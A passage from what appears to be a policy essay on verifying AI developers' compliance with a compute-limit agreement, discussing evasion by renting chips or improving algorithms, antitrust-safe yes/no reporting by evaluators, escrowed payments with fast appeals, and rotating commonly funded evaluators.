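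Some evasion would still be hard to catch. A developer could rent chips through another company, so evaluators would need to see its contracts as well as its data centres. Researchers could also find a better algorithm using very little compute and then get more from every chip-hour they were still allowed, which neither a compute cap nor an evaluator could prevent.

The evaluators' reports need as much care as their access. If evaluators passed one developer's research plans to another, they would be helping competitors exchange the information of most concern under antitrust law. The agent that holds the payments only needs to know whether a developer kept to the limit that month. A monthly yes or no would also be enough for the other members, and it would come soon enough even for the fierce competitors in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

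A wrong answer from an evaluator would stop the payments and might set off the race, so the members would need someone to hear an appeal within days, with the money staying in escrow until then. The members could also pay all the evaluators from a common fund and rotate them between companies, because an evaluator whose income depends on the company it inspects has a reason to answer yes.
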